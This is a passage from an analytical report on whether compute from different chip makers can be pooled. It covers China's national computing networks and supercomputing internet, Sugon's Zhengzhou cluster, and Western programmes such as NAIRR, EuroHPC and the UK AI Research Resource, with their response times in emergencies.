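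The 7% and 14% figures come from different platforms, so the rise doesn't measure progress. "Gathered" may also mean little more than "registered". The ministry's platform had issued nearly 12 million identifiers, and 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】工信部：建設國家算力互聯互通節點，構建國家算力體系* (2026) describes regional nodes that register compute, help customers select it, schedule its use and monitor it. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that the government had approved 17 of these nodes. It also describes a national marketplace where over 200 providers offer more than 2,000 computing products. A customer who buys one of these products has chosen a provider, and probably a type of chip.

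By September 2026, the ministry claimed to have achieved nationwide monitoring. In China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), He Baohong of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, Chen's think tank, says that policy attention has shifted to whether companies can find, schedule and use the compute. The academy's analysis that month found that only seven provinces had filled more than 75% of their racks and that there were many obstacles to scheduling work across regions, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026).

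The National Supercomputing Internet looks more like a working pool. By August 2025 it linked over 30 centres, including ones in Taiyuan, Wuhan and Qingdao, and served 648,000 users. 中評社's *七城算力中心接入國家超算互聯網* (2025) puts the domestic share of the network's compute at over 95%. Wu's *Core node of national supercomputing network goes online in Zhengzhou* (2026) reports that the network had more than 250,000 GPU cards by July 2026.

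Much of this pool is a single cluster. ECNS's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) reports that in April the network had over 200,000 GPUs, including 60,000 in a cluster that the Chinese company Sugon built in Zhengzhou. By July the Zhengzhou site had about 100,000, or two-fifths of the network's total. The site therefore accounted for about 40,000 of the roughly 50,000 GPUs the network added in those three months. Sugon probably added more usable compute by extending this one cluster than the network did by connecting other owners' chips.

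Even a large cluster from one maker needs a lot of software porting. According to Global Times' *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (2026), developers have optimised over 300 applications for Sugon's 100,000-card system, and over 20 of them run on all of it. If these state media claims are right, fewer than a tenth of the optimised applications can use the whole cluster.

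A much smaller site in Zhangjiang, Shanghai, has a more mixed set of chips. Its ten servers hold 80 accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and the Chinese maker Muxi. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes the site and presents software that measures what each type of chip actually delivers, without changing the training and inference programs.

The site's chips show why such measurements matter. Its 16 Nvidia H20s are rated at 2.4 H100e combined, while its eight AMD MI300Xs are rated at 10.6, over four times as much. But the H20s can together read 64 terabytes a second from memory, compared with 42 for the MI300Xs. A good scheduler would therefore send long prompts to the AMD chips and small-batch decode to the H20s. The published results include a delay of 62 milliseconds for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 14 milliseconds for scheduling a training task.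 Neither figure is evidence that a single job ran on chips from several makers.

Some Chinese laboratories claim to have trained large models on mixed accelerators, including with the Nanhu framework that the World Internet Conference (2025) describes. But there seems to be no public record of an ordinary customer's job running across chip families on any of the national networks.

### Losses from distance

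China's planners also worry about distance, which causes different losses from mixing chips. In October 2026, the network scientist Liu Yunjie proposed a "high-speed rail" for computing power in the Communist Party's journal *Qiushi*. He cites tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart was 98% as efficient as training at one site, according to the translation in Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*. Liu is chief scientist at a laboratory that works on such networks, so his figure needs independent confirmation. Even if it is right, it measures the effect of distance and is little evidence of how well Nvidia and Ascend chips can be joined.

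Long links can also work much worse than this, which could ruin a coupled job. Liu reports that on traditional networks, losing more than 0.5% of data packets halves transmission efficiency, and losing more than 1% reduces it almost to zero.

Network delay hardly affects a search for flaws by independent copies of a model. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through optical fibre, which is negligible for an agent that spends minutes on each file. Reuters reports that many of China's western data centres missed the government's 20-millisecond latency target, which matters for uses such as high-frequency trading. A search for flaws could still use those centres if the model worked on their chips.

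It is therefore hard to tell how much of China's idle capacity an emergency effort could use. Some chips are idle because they are far from customers or because local governments built too many data centres, and neither would hinder a flaw search much. Others are idle because their owners can't get software to run well on them, and a coalition would face the same problem. The estimate of 20–30% utilisation doesn't separate these causes.

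### Research programmes with mixed machines

Research programmes outside China are less ambitious. They don't try to combine different machines into one system, and their users normally know which chips they will get.

The US National Science Foundation launched the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 with other agencies and technology companies. The pilot offers time on Nvidia-based university supercomputers, cloud credits and access to less common accelerators, such as the Cerebras chips at Argonne National Laboratory. Researchers choose a resource from a catalogue and explain in a short proposal why their project suits it. If reviewers approve the proposal, the researchers get an allocation on that resource, and its staff help them get started.

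EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, has machines with several kinds of chip. LUMI in Finland uses AMD's MI250X, Leonardo in Italy uses a version of Nvidia's A100, and JUPITER in Germany uses Nvidia's GH200. Applicants for large allocations name the system they want and show that their code runs well on it. They can use a small benchmark allocation to collect this evidence, or a development allocation to port the code first. Specialists at the supercomputing centres help with porting and tuning.

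Each EuroHPC machine has its own job queue and storage, so an ordinary job can't span LUMI and Leonardo. EuroHPC is building a federation platform to give users a single login and make moving data between sites easier. The platform would save researchers some administrative work, but they would still need a version of their code for each kind of chip.

The UK's AI Research Resource started with two machines that use different chips. Dawn in Cambridge has 1,024 Intel GPUs, and Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia GH200s. PyTorch users on Dawn have to switch from Nvidia's software to Intel's. Even a project that already uses Nvidia chips may need changes for Isambard-AI, because the GH200 combines the GPU with an Arm processor. Programs compiled for the x86 processors in most servers have to be recompiled to run on it. Users of the JUPITER supercomputer, which also uses GH200s, face the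 same problem.

| Programme | Accelerators | How users get a machine | Porting help | Ordinary jobs across chip families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2NET | Nvidia and at least five Chinese makers | Choose a chip in the job form | Templates and software images | No public example |
| National Supercomputing Internet | Over 95% domestic compute | Choose a service on the platform | Ready-made applications and models | No public example |
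| NAIRR pilot | Nvidia, Cerebras and others | Request a resource in a proposal | Staff at each site | No |
| EuroHPC | AMD, Nvidia | Name a system in the application | Trial allocations and specialists | No |
| UK AI Research Resource | Intel, Nvidia | Apply for time on one of the machines | Staff at the host universities | No |

The pattern strongly suggests that working pools match tasks to machines instead of merging the machines. JUPITER is a partial exception because it is designed to let one job use both its GPUs and a separate section of ordinary processors. But the same organisation planned both sections and the network between them, and a coalition that borrowed existing clusters would have no such common design.

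A project can still use several chip families if it divides its work into separate jobs. In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI reported training its 7-billion-parameter OLMo model twice, once on LUMI's AMD chips and once on Nvidia A100s at a cloud company. Both runs covered about 2 trillion tokens, and the two models performed almost identically in the institute's tests. The runs were far longer than the loss checks on mixed training runs, and they are good evidence that careful engineers can get equivalent results from two makers' chips. However, the institute compared separately trained models and did not test moving a finished model from one maker's chips to the other's.

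Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, comes closest to what a flaw search requires. In 2020 hundreds of thousands of people ran its software on home computers, many of them with Nvidia or AMD GPUs. A central server gave each computer its own piece of work, so the project could use several chip families at once. Its developers had to maintain software for all these chips, but it was much smaller than the software a frontier language model requires.

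### How fast a public pool can respond

Public research programmes normally work too slowly for an emergency. A large EuroHPC allocation can take months from application to first use, although small trial allocations are faster. Most of that time goes into peer review and fair competition between projects, and a government could suspend both in a crisis.

In March 2020, government agencies, universities and companies in the United States formed the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium to share their computers with scientists. Scientists submitted short proposals, which reviewers assessed as they arrived, often within days, and a separate committee matched the successful ones to suitable machines. The consortium eventually had over 40 members and supported more than 100 projects. This suggests that owners of very different computers can agree to share them quickly when the danger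 is clear.

But the consortium had an easier technical task than a coalition would. Many of its users ran molecular simulation programs that developers had been adapting to supercomputers for years, so a(t) was already high for those programs on the first day. The committee could also choose from over 100 separate projects to give each machine work that suited it, while a coalition with one new model would have much less choice.

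The owner of a closed model might also refuse to put its weights on a machine that thousands of researchers use. Public programmes provide little evidence on this, because their users mostly bring their own code or open models. The programmes also provide no evidence on whether a cloud company would displace paying customers to help a common defence.

Borrowing all five public supercomputers in an emergency would also add very little to what the large cloud companies have. LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER, Dawn and Isambard-AI together have about 37,000 H100e, or 0.2% of the world total at the end of 2025. The machines could be much more useful before an emergency, when a developer whose model runs only on Nvidia chips could use LUMI to find out what breaks on AMD's.
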